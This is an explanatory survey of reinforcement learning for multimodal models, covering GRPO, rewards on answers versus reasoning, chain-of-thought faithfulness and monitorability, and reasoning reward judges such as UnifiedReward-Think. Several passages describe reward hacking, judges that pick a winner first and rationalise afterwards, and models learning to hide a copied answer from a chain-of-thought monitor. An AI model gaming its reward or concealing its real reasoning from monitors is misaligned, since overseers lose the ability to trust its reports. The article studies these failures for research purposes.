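# Rewarding Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Reinforcement Learning of Multimodal Models

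## How answers and reasoning are rewarded in reinforcement learning

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces images or video as well as text. Most have a large language model at the core, joined to other networks that convert pictures or sound into a form the language model can process alongside words. GPT-4o, Gemini and the open Qwen-VL models are examples. Like a text-only model, a multimodal model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers now commonly train it to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer.

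*Reinforced MLLM* (Zhou, Qiu et al., 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for multimodal models, describes chain-of-thought generation as sampling in two stages. The model first samples the reasoning steps given the input and the question, then samples the answer given the input, the question and those steps. The model can therefore still use the image when it writes the answer, and nothing in the procedure forces the answer to follow from the steps. The answer may come from the reasoning, directly from the image, or from a habit learned in training, such as a preference for option C.

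In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. When a question has a known answer, simple code can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the known one. When it doesn't, for example when deciding which of two generated pictures better fits a caption, developers use a reward model, or judge, which scores or ranks outputs. Judges used to learn mostly from human preferences, but their labels increasingly come from another model. Labels, scores, rankings and example reasoning produced by a model are usually called AI-generated feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a typical recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses, four times per pair with the order shuffled, kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and trained a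 helpfulness judge on those 66,000 pairs. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o's written reasoning to begin training a judge that reasons before it chooses.

DeepSeek's paper appeared in January 2025 and mattered far more for its other reward, which involved no judge. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of the model, gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. It did not depend on what the reasoning claimed. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

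Within months, other groups applied the method to images and video. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) lists Visual-RFT (visual perception), Video-R1 (video) and Vision-R1 (mathematics with figures) among the early examples. The method suited these models because many vision tasks already come with annotated correct answers, as VLM-R1's developers noticed according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025). Huang and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions, a very common format for multimodal data, give a right-or-wrong reward without any external grader. By the end of the year, *InSight-o3* (2025) cited a dozen papers that applied the method to multimodal models, as well as reinforcement learning stages in the larger InternVL3.5 and Keye-VL1.5.

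### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The previous standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model in training, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of several responses to the same question as the baseline.

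1. The current model writes a group of *G* responses to one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, *DeepSeek-R1* 16.
2. Each response *i* gets a reward $r_i$.
3. Each reward becomes an advantage, which measures how far the response stands above or below its group. With $m$ for the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ for their standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for responses with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any probability too far in one round, and a penalty term holds the model near a reference copy of itself.

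Only differences in reward within the group matter. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. The format reward soon stops mattering for the same reason. Once every response follows the format, they all receive the same format reward, which cancels when the group mean is subtracted.

In the basic version, which *DeepSeekMath* calls outcome supervision, every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning or the final answer and regardless of what the reasoning claims.

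### Four responses to one picture

Suppose a photograph shows three red cups and two blue cups, and the question is how many more red cups there are than blue. The correct answer is 1. The model writes four responses, and each gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Response | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Three red, two blue; 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
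| B | Four red, three blue; 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Three red, two blue; 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Three red, one blue; 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages come out at exactly +1, +1, −1 and −1. (This takes the standard deviation over the whole group, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Dividing by *G* − 1 instead gives ±0.87 and changes nothing of substance.)

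Response B misreads the picture twice, but the errors cancel and its answer is right, so its reasoning gets the same advantage as A's sound reasoning. Response C counts and subtracts correctly but then gives the wrong answer, so training discourages its sound reasoning as strongly as D's flawed reasoning. Huang and colleagues describe both cases in multiple-choice training. They say the positive advantage on flawed reasoning reinforces whatever shortcut produced the right letter, and the negative advantage on sound reasoning pushes the model towards shorter, more hedged traces.

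The lucky response, B, would get an even larger advantage if it were the only correct one of the four. The rewards would then be 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so B's advantage would be about +1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which the responses hardly vary in correctness. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but B would still score higher as the only correct response (0.75) than when A is also correct (0.5). A correct answer to a hard question, where few responses are right, therefore gets a large advantage however the model reached it.

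Rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning when the answer depends on it, because I think lucky guesses average out over many questions. A model that miscounts cups will get most counting questions wrong, so over thousands of questions careful counting earns more reward than careless counting. The AIME result is good evidence for this, since those answers are numbers that a model can rarely guess, and whatever raised the score had to be a way of finding the number. On a four-option question, however, a blind guess is right one time in four, and a multimodal model can often do much better than that by answering from the picture without using its own reasoning text. When the answer does not depend on the reasoning, rewarding the answer does not systematically correct the reasoning, and errors in it can persist indefinitely.

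Researchers disagree about what answer-only training improves. *AdaReasoner* (2026) argues that it targets reasoning and leaves perception largely alone, so errors from misread images build up along the chain. In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse on video questions. GRPO mainly improved their model's perception, while the reasoning often stopped matching the answer. They attribute this to the reward on the final answer, which encourages shortcuts, and to the penalty that keeps the model close to its reference copy. Both findings are compatible with the cup example, which has a misreading in B and a mismatch between reasoning and answer in C.

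### Correct, consistent, grounded, faithful

The reward captures only some of the differences among the four responses. Responses A and B are correct, meaning that their final answers match the key.

A trace is **consistent** if its reasoning, read on its own, leads to its answer. A, B and D are consistent, but C is not, because its reasoning leads to 1 and its answer is 2. A trace is **grounded** if its claims about the image are true. A and C are grounded, but B and D are not. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) defines these two properties for spatial questions and points out that a trace can have either without the other, as B and C do here.

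A response is **faithful** if its stated reasoning is what produced the answer. This depends on the model's computation, so we cannot judge it from the table for any response except C, whose stated reasoning plainly did not produce the 2. Response A is correct, consistent and grounded, and the model may have counted the cups, subtracted, and written down the result. But it may instead have learned in training that the answer to "how many more" questions is usually 1, chosen 1 immediately, and written a count that fits. The text would be the same, but in the second case A would be unfaithful.

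B may well be faithful despite its errors. If the model did see four red cups and three blue ones and subtracted, B accurately describes how it reached the answer, even though it misdescribes the picture.

To tell the two versions of A apart, one has to go beyond the single response. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by prediction. An observer sees the model's answer to one question and has to predict its answer to a related one, first without the chain of thought and then with it. A faithful chain of thought should improve the prediction. For the cups, the related question might use a photograph with five red cups and two blue. An observer who has read A's reasoning will predict 3, and the model that counts will give 3, but the model with the habit will give 1 again. (Other tests plant a hint in the question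 and look for it in the reasoning.)

Some papers use "faithful" more loosely. Kancheti and colleagues, for example, call reasoning faithful when it is consistent and grounded, and A meets that standard even if the count played no part in the answer.

**Monitorability** is how well a human or automated reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect what the model does. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* tests it by introducing an influence that changes the model's answer and asking a monitor that reads only the chain of thought to detect that influence. Faithfulness and monitorability often occur together, but either can occur alone. If D's reasoning faithfully records a miscount, a monitor that sees the text but not the photograph cannot detect the miscount. Conversely, suppose "1" is printed in a corner of the photograph and the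 model copies it as its answer. If the reasoning mentions the printed digit in passing but presents the count as the reason for the answer, it is unfaithful, but a monitor can still detect the copying.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for treating faithfulness and monitorability separately. It describes cases in which a monitor succeeded while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the behaviour. The monitor was useful in these cases even though nobody had verified that the reasoning traces were faithful.

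### Rewarding the reasoning

An answer-only reward depends on the final answer, and sometimes the format, but not on the content of the reasoning, so it gives A and B the same score. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* that scoring benchmarks by their answers scales well but cannot distinguish a lucky guess from correct reasoning.

The natural remedy is a reasoning reward, which depends on the content of the chain of thought. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for GRPO in which a judge scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps from that point on. With an accurate step judge, B's miscount would lower its reward. Zhou and colleagues list the judge's accuracy as the main obstacle, because judging intermediate steps is difficult to automate. A judge that reads only the text and checks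 whether the reasoning leads to the answer passes B and D and fails C. To catch B's miscount, the judge must also see the photograph.

A harder problem comes from the training itself. The model is under pressure to produce whatever scores well, and text that pleases a judge is a different target from good reasoning, however much the two overlap. Developers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. DeepSeek refused to use learned judges on reasoning tasks at all, for answers or for steps, because it had observed that they succumb to reward hacking in large-scale training. (For the final DeepSeek-R1 it kept rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks and used learned judges only on general requests. There the helpfulness judge saw only the closing summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but the judge for harmful content read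 the reasoning too. A further reward, on both kinds of task, counted the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language.)

Groups that do reward reasoning try to keep the model from gaming the reward. Kancheti and colleagues reward consistency and accurate sentences about the image only when the answer is correct. Otherwise the model could earn both rewards for a wrong answer with coherent reasoning and an accurate description, like a version of D with an accurate count and a bad subtraction. Chen and colleagues also give their consistency bonus only for correct answers, and they cap the measure behind it so that the model gains nothing by driving it to extremes. These precautions are sensible, but they address only the ways of gaming the reward that researchers have anticipated.

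Reasoning rewards do not measure faithfulness. A judge with the photograph can check consistency and grounding, but the two versions of A have identical text, so any judge that relies on the text will score them alike. A reasoning reward can therefore make the text more coherent and more accurate about the image without making it a truer account of how the model got its answer. It can also make the account less faithful. In the example of the photograph with the printed "1", a judge might mark down any response that mentions the printed digit, since copying it is cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer copying the digit or by copying it without mentioning it, and the judge's score is the same either way. If training finds the second solution, a monitor can no longer use that mention to detect the copying.

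Developers can also notice the first kind of failure much more easily than the second. After answer-only training, anyone can compare B's reasoning with the photograph and see that it is wrong. This check is less reliable after training on a reasoning reward, because that training has selected for reasoning that a reader will accept.

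## UnifiedReward-Think: an AI judge that reasons before it chooses

Judges that write out their reasoning before choosing existed before the reinforcement learning methods of 2025. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless using a model's preferences in place of human ones, though people still supplied the preferences about helpfulness. They gave a language model called the feedback model a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, and asked which reply was less harmful. In the basic version, the feedback model answered at once, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each reply. They then trained a judge on these probabilities. If the feedback model gave reply A 70%, the judge learned to prefer A with 70% confidence.

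In a second version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better reply, so the model put nearly 100% on that reply even when the choice was close, and the probabilities stopped being informative. Chatbots trained with these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Forcing every probability into the range from 20% to 80% helped, and 40% to 60% worked better, although the narrower range discards almost all of the confidence. Such judges usually turn the difference between two scores into a probability with the logistic function, so a 99% label corresponds to a score difference of about 4.6 and a 60% label to about 0.4. With reasoning and the narrower range, the final chatbot seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained without reasoning.

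Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, measured how reasoning affected an AI judge's labels. They asked PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, to explain which of two texts was better, fed the explanation back to it, and then read off its choice. With a short prompt, agreement with human preferences rose from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries, from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpful dialogue and from 69.4% to 70.6% on harmless dialogue. With more detailed instructions, the gain was 0.6 points on summaries, 0.2 on helpfulness and zero on harmlessness. Averaging over several explanations reduced agreement. These effects are small, and with three to four thousand examples per task, a one-point difference is not far outside chance variation. The judge's size mattered much more. Agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% to 62.7% when the researchers replaced the largest PaLM 2 with the smallest.

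Both groups only prompted an existing model to reason. In May 2025, at least two groups used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning itself in judges that look at images. One judge, *R1-Reward* (2025), compares answers to questions about images. The other, UnifiedReward-Think, from Wang and colleagues at Fudan University, Tencent and other institutions, also compares generated images and videos.

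### Three training stages

UnifiedReward-Think picks the better of two images or videos made from the same caption, or the better of two answers to a question about an image or video. It scores each candidate out of ten on several dimensions, such as fit with the caption, aesthetics and realism, then adds up the scores to choose a winner. It was developed from UnifiedReward, an earlier judge from the same group that covered the same tasks but chose directly or after a brief justification.

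In the first stage, the cold start, Wang and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of generated images, each labeled with the better image, and had GPT-4o reason about every pair in the scoring format. They kept the roughly 5,000 traces whose verdict matched the label and trained the judge to imitate them. Random guessing would also match half of the labels, so unless they discarded many traces for other reasons, the filter probably kept many verdicts that were correct only by chance. But this stage was meant to teach the judge little more than the format, and the finished judge scored about the same when they used a weaker teacher, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

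The second stage used the rest of the preference data, about 95,000 pairs covering images and video. The judge reasoned about each pair, and Wang and colleagues again kept the traces that ended in the labelled verdict, a method called rejection sampling. They then trained the judge on these traces, so it was now imitating its own successful traces instead of GPT-4o's.

GRPO came last, on the pairs that the judge had got wrong. For each pair the judge wrote eight responses. A response earned 1 point for putting its reasoning and answer in the required tags and 1 point for naming the labelled winner:

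$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{accuracy}}$$

This is an answer-only reward because it doesn't depend on the scores and comments in the reasoning. As with the cups, a correct verdict that is rare in its group gets a large advantage even if it was a lucky guess (about +2.65 for one out of eight). Correct verdicts were probably rare on pairs the judge had already got wrong. Some of these pairs must be hard, but others probably have doubtful labels, and on those the training rewards whatever reasoning leads to the doubtful answer.

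Both people and models labelled the pairs, but Wang and colleagues indicate which only through the names of the datasets and the titles of the papers they cite. People appear to have labelled about 41,000 of the roughly 105,000 pairs, including 25,600 image pairs from a collection of human votes and about 12,400 pairs of images and videos gathered by the annotation company Rapidata. A language model supplied the preferences for 17,000 pairs of answers about videos. Wang and colleagues do not say who chose the winners in the remaining 47,000 or so, which include 30,000 pairs of answers about images. GPT-4o's reasoning was used only in the cold start, and only where its verdict agreed with the existing label.

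### What each stage added

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each version picked the labelled winner. VLRewardBench tests judgements of answers about images, and the other three columns test judgements of generated images and videos. Random guessing would score about 50% in every column.

| Version | VLRewardBench | GenAI-Bench, images | GenAI-Bench, video | VideoGen-RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
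| UnifiedReward (base) | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| After cold start | 66.9 | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| After GRPO (full judge) | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| Full judge, answering without written reasoning | 73.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 |
| Base plus GRPO, no reasoning at any stage | 69.0 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |

The cold start, which taught the judge only the reasoning format, made it slightly worse than the base judge. Rejection sampling then improved it more than GRPO did on all four benchmarks (5.2 points against 1.7 on VLRewardBench), although Wang and colleagues write that GRPO brought the most substantial gains. Part of the gain from rejection sampling only made up for the loss in the cold start. When gains are measured from the base judge instead, rejection sampling contributed more on the two image benchmarks and GRPO more on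 the two video benchmarks.

The gain on VLRewardBench comes almost entirely from pairs that test whether an answer describes things that are not in the picture, where accuracy rose from 58.1% to 72.7%. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points on general questions and 0.9 points on questions that require complex reasoning, from 65.1% to 66.0%, still below GPT-4o's 70.5%. The training seems to have improved the judge's ability to check answers against the image, but hardly its ability to follow difficult arguments. Changing the starting model helped more with reasoning, as a version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 74.2% on those questions.

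The figures for generated images and videos exclude ties, meaning pairs in which people found both candidates equally good. Wang and colleagues deliberately left ties out of the training data, so their judge always names a winner. They argue that a judge used in reinforcement learning should make clear decisions between candidates that differ only slightly. When ties count, the version that answers without written reasoning falls below the base judge on the GenAI-Bench videos, with 57.8% against 60.7%. The full judge has no score that includes ties.

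### Does a correct verdict validate the reasoning?

Wang and colleagues recognise that a judge can reach the right verdict with reasoning that does not support it, and say that GPT-4o and earlier judges often do. Their proposed solution is to have the judge score each candidate on several dimensions and derive the verdict from the totals. They argue that "verifying the correctness of the final answer implicitly validates the reasoning trajectory". If they are right, it is enough to reward the judge for its final answer alone.

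One of their own examples is a good test. The judge compares two images of a boy eating ramen in a restaurant.

| Dimension | Image 1 | Image 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic consistency (fit with the caption) | 9 | 8 |
| Aesthetics | 8 | 7 |
| Authenticity | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 26 | 22 |

The judge concludes that Image 1 is better. A reader can predict this verdict from the totals, 26 against 22, so the trace is consistent in the sense defined earlier. The judge learned to match its verdict to its totals in the first two stages, and the GRPO reward checks neither the addition nor the match. A trace that totalled 26 against 22 and then chose Image 2 would earn the full reward if the label favoured Image 2.

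The reward does not check the scores against the images. With three dimensions scored from 1 to 10, there are a million ways to score two images, and slightly under half put Image 1 ahead. If the label favours Image 1, all of those that do earn the same reward, even if they praise Image 1 for qualities it lacks. The comments in the ramen example don't show whether the judge based its scores on the images. The judge takes points off Image 2 under all three headings for its close focus on the boy's face. It may be responding to a real flaw, but it could also have formed an overall preference first and then chosen scores to match.

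With two candidates, a wrong score sheet often leads to the right winner, so a correct verdict doesn't validate the dimension-by-dimension reasoning behind it. Suppose a judge either identifies the better candidate or picks at random. To be right on 73.8% of pairs, it must identify the better candidate in 47.6% of them and pick at random in the other 52.4%, where half of its picks are right. Lucky picks then make up 26.2 of every 73.8 correct verdicts, or about 36%. Real judges usually fall somewhere between these two cases, so the figure is only an illustration, but guesses succeed far more often here than on a math problem with a numerical answer.

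Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested this difference on text judges by comparing the critiques that judges wrote before choosing between two chatbot replies with critiques written by people. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge from the RM-R1 family. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. The measure also counts a critique as flawed if it gives a good reason the human annotator did not think of, and the researchers checked their automatic comparison on only 49 hand-labelled examples. But the contrast between the two tasks is too large for these limitations to explain fully.

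Rewarding a judge only for its verdict can make its reasons worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the reasons that human experts gave for their preferences into separate points and counts how many a text judge also made. Before reinforcement learning, the judge recovered 25.1% of the human points on general tasks and 23.9% on creative writing. After GRPO with a reward for the verdict only, these figures fell to 21.1% and 16.8%. The share of its reasons that praised one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, which suggests that the judge often picked a winner first and then found something to praise in it.

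They also give an example in which two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, judge two sets of advertising slogans meant to stay under 100 characters. Both choose the right set. The stronger o3 notices that the losing slogans exceed the limit and omit the product's name. The smaller o3-mini praises the winner for its emoji and for labeling the slogans as under 100 characters in a heading, and makes none of the human expert's four points.

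Neither study used judges that score each dimension and add up the scores. This structure may well prevent some of these failures, especially reasoning that supports one candidate followed by a verdict for the other. There is strong indirect evidence that UnifiedReward-Think got better at looking at pictures, since it could hardly have improved by 14.6 points at spotting invented details otherwise. But Wang and colleagues report only the accuracy of verdicts and some example traces. They did not ask people whether the scores for each dimension were right, so the gain could come from a better overall impression of the image as easily as from better reasoning about it.

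### The judge without its written reasoning

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained judge without written reasoning, and its accuracy fell only slightly. It dropped from 73.8% to 73.1% on VLRewardBench, or about nine of the 1,250 test questions, and by 0.6 to 0.7 points on each of the three generation benchmarks. Even without written reasoning, the judge did better than GPT-4o, the base judge and the version trained with GRPO but no reasoning.

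They conclude that writing out thousands of careful comparisons taught the judge what to look for, and that it now does the same analysis without putting it into words. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) support this in *Joint Reward Modeling*. They trained an image-editing judge to rank edited images and, at the same time, to reproduce explanations written by GPT-5. When judging, it produces only a score. It picked the right image in 85.1% of cases on their main benchmark, against 79.2% for the same judge trained on rankings alone.

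Their control experiments make the result more convincing. When they shuffled the explanations so that each one belonged to a different pair of images, accuracy fell to 68.3%, so extra text in training does not explain the gain. Plain descriptions of the images, with no evaluation, brought accuracy to 82.3%, about half of the total gain. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from attending to the picture and some from the evaluation. A judge can clearly benefit from explanations in training even if it writes none when judging. However, these explanations came from a stronger model, whereas UnifiedReward-Think learned mostly from its own.

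The other reading is that the written reasoning adds little because the verdict never depended on it much. On this reading, the judge forms a preference first and then fills in scores that lead to it, so training improved the preference and the scores changed with it. The 69.0% result for GRPO without reasoning seems to count against this, since the two judges differ by about four points when neither writes anything. But the comparison isn't clean, because the judge trained without reasoning skipped the cold start and the rejection sampling, and so missed a whole round of training on correct verdicts.

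A fairer comparison uses another of the paper's experiments, in which Wang and colleagues left out only the rejection sampling. That judge, with reasoning, scored 70.4% on VLRewardBench, against 69.0% for GRPO without reasoning, and the two differed by 0.3 to 0.8 points on the other three benchmarks. Reasoning still helped, but by much less than in the headline figures. Separating the two readings properly would require a judge trained on the same pairs in the same stages, with the reasoning removed throughout.

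Both readings may be partly true, and they have the same consequence for supervision. If the judge can reach nearly the same verdicts without writing its reasons, a correct verdict is weak evidence that the written reasons produced it.

### From verdicts to rewards for image generators

Such a judge is meant to train other models. Common image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture over many steps. To apply GRPO, developers add randomness to each step, so that each step has a probability that training can raise or lower. GRPO's group is then a set of images made from one caption. Video generators work in the same way.

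A judge like UnifiedReward-Think gives no reward to a single image, only a winner for a pair. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), by the same group of researchers and others, turns the verdicts into rewards by comparing every image in the group with every other one. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of these comparisons it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of comparisons won by image } i}{G - 1}$$

Suppose the first of four images beats the other three, the second beats the last two, and the third beats the fourth. Their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

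The alternative is to score each image separately and use the score as the reward. Scores of good images are often very close together, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so four images with scores of 8.00, 8.01, 8.02 and 8.03 receive the same spread of advantages as in the example above. If these small differences are errors in the judge's scoring, the generator learns from the errors. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, a generator trained to maximise UnifiedReward's scores drifted towards dark images, which evidently received higher scores. Converting the same judge's scores into win rates made the drift much weaker, and a judge that compared pairs directly gave the best results overall.

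Win rates do not remove the problem when the judge has to pick a winner every time. If four images are equally good, a judge that cannot declare a tie still ranks them, and the generator still receives nonzero advantages. Random choices would cancel out over many captions, but a consistent preference, such as one for dark images, would not. Leaving ties out of UnifiedReward-Think's training therefore has a drawback that its accuracy figures don't measure.

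The generator receives only the win rate, not the judge's reasoning, so a judge with bad reasons would do no harm as long as its verdicts stayed good. But training gradually changes the generator's images, and the judge's shortcuts may fail on images unlike those it learned them from. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* offers some evidence from text. It compares a chatbot trained with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts to the same chatbot trained with a judge also rewarded for giving the reasons people gave. The second version scored higher on an independent creative writing benchmark (69.1 against 62.0), but its lead on a set of hard general prompts (21.2 against 19.1) was within the margin of error.

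Reasoning also makes the judge slow. Comparing every pair in a group of eight images takes 28 long written analyses, for every caption in every round of training. Yang and colleagues designed their editing judge to learn from explanations but write none, largely to avoid this delay. An image editor trained with it improved about twice as much on two editing benchmarks as one trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

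### Later reasoning judges

Since then, researchers have changed the criteria, the reward and the way the judge looks at the material. UnifiedReward-Think mostly applied the same few dimensions to every pair. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes its direct successor, UnifiedReward-Flex, which keeps three standard dimensions but breaks them down differently for each caption and adds new ones when the content calls for them. For a video with a lot of physical contact, it might add a dimension for movement and physics. UnifiedReward-Flex names a winner on each dimension and then an overall winner, without adding up scores.

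The successor's training also treats a correct verdict as insufficient evidence of good reasoning. After learning to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, the judge writes two evaluations of the same pair. If only one reaches the labelled verdict, training favours that one. If both do, a closed commercial model picks the one with better reasoning, people check its choice, and training favours the evaluation it picked. The researchers report that choosing between correct evaluations in this way made the judge more accurate, and that generators trained with this judge (FLUX for images, Wan for video) improved more than those trained with earlier judges.

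*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge first write a checklist of yes-or-no questions suited to each image. The judge then answers them, summarises the answers by dimension and gives a score. Experts helped to refine and check the checklists in the training data, which has about 20,000 examples of image generation and 28,000 of image editing.

The judge scores each image by itself, but the reinforcement learning stage uses pairs. At first its reward for a pair grew with the difference between the two scores, through the same logistic function as in the *Constitutional AI* example:

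$$M = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s^+ - s^- - m}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the better and the worse image, $m$ is a margin and $\tau$ controls how steeply the reward rises. The judge could always increase its reward slightly by moving the scores further apart, even when they were already in the right order, so its scores drifted to the two ends of the scale. Bai and colleagues replaced this with a reward of 1 whenever a score is more than $m$ away, in the right direction, from the average score given to the other image, and 0 otherwise. Once the gap is wide enough, widening it no longer increases the reward. Anthropic's researchers saw similar overconfidence in 2022 and limited it by hand. The new reward removes the incentive for overconfidence, but it still depends only on the score and the format, so this stage does not reward the judge for a good checklist.

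Other groups found reasoning judges hard to train for related reasons. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that video judges choose better when they reason first than when they only output a score. But when the reasoning and the score form one piece of text, GRPO has to train both together, and training fluctuated strongly. The paper's own judge, DeScore, separates the two. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) used reinforcement learning on human preferences to improve a judge for edited images that still made mistakes after learning to reason from examples. The annotators could also label two images as equally good.

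Two papers address the link between the judge's scores and the images. *VR-Thinker* (2025) lets a video judge go back to the visual material while it reasons, instead of seeing it only once at the start, which matters most for long videos. This gives the judge a better chance of describing the video correctly, but does not reward it for doing so. *ReasonEdit* (2026) does, using a second model to score the judge's critique of an edited image for logic (30% of the total), accuracy (40%) and usefulness (30%). Accuracy means agreement with the images and the editing instruction, and it gets the largest weight partly because models already do better on the other two. Such a reward could have caught a false remark about the ramen if the second model interpreted the picture accurately enough.

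*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) still used a simple reward, giving its reasoning judge 1 for choosing the labelled winner and 0 for choosing the other, much as UnifiedReward-Think did a year earlier.

The best evidence on rewarding a judge's reasons comes from the two studies of text judges, which had human reasons to compare with. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a bonus when the verdict is right and the critique matches the main points of a human critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a judge needs both. Training with this reward raised the share of human points its judge recovered on general tasks from 25.1% to 37.2%. The smaller of its two models also reached 79.1% accuracy on JudgeBench, a difficult test for judges, compared with 70.0% after training on verdicts alone.

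When the researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, the judge's verdicts began to contradict its reasoning. The method needs people to write down why they prefer one answer, which is expensive. Language models can't yet replace them. The best of the 19 models the researchers tested recovered only around 40% of the points human experts made.

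## GRPO-CARE and ACRE: rewarding reasoning that leads to the answer

GRPO-CARE (Chen et al., June 2025) and ACRE, short for Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning (Huang et al., October 2025), both add a reward to GRPO for consistency, meaning reasoning that leads to the answer given. Both groups had found that when GRPO rewarded multimodal models only for their answers, the models became more accurate, but their reasoning matched their answers less often. Both methods get the consistency reward from the model in training or a copy of it, which avoids the expense of paying people to write out their reasoning.

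### How far consistency falls

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called SEED-Bench-R1. The model watches a video filmed from the viewpoint of someone doing an everyday task, reads the person's goal, and picks the next action from several options. The right answer is what the person did next, and the wrong options are other actions from the same video. The roughly 50,000 training questions all come from kitchen videos. The test has three levels: kitchen videos from the same source, kitchens the model has not seen, and a broader set that also covers hobbies, recreation and work.

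They trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 of these questions. GRPO with an answer-only reward raised accuracy from 38.4% to 52.3% on the first level and from 31.3% to 46.7% on the third. Training the model to imitate example reasoning raised it less, to 46.2% and 42.7%. GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer in only 57.9% of the GRPO model's responses. For one golf video, the model reasoned that the player should move the ball to the tee but answered "hit ball with club".

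A rate of 57.9% is low, but Chen and colleagues give no rate for the model before training, so we can't tell whether training lowered it. Huang and colleagues measured the rate before and after training. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had learned to imitate written reasoning, trained it with GRPO on 9,200 multiple-choice questions about images and videos, and had GPT-4o-mini judge consistency. The rate fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista (math problems with figures) and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU (specialist questions about videos). Human experts who read 50 responses per benchmark also found a drop, but of only three responses on one and two on the other. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.4% on MathVista and fell from 61.3% to 60.8% on MMVU, so only MathVista shows better answers with worse consistency.

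These are small changes, and the larger studies that followed make a better case. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, trained four Qwen models on spatial questions, math and visual puzzles. They collected about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of training and had GPT-5 judge them. Inconsistency persisted throughout and often grew. It was lowest on visual perception, where a model can often read the answer straight off the picture, and higher on math and puzzles. (Their smallest model was inconsistent on 100% of one set of puzzles. The judge also counted a response as inconsistent if it found no conclusion in the reasoning, so the model had probably stopped writing any.)

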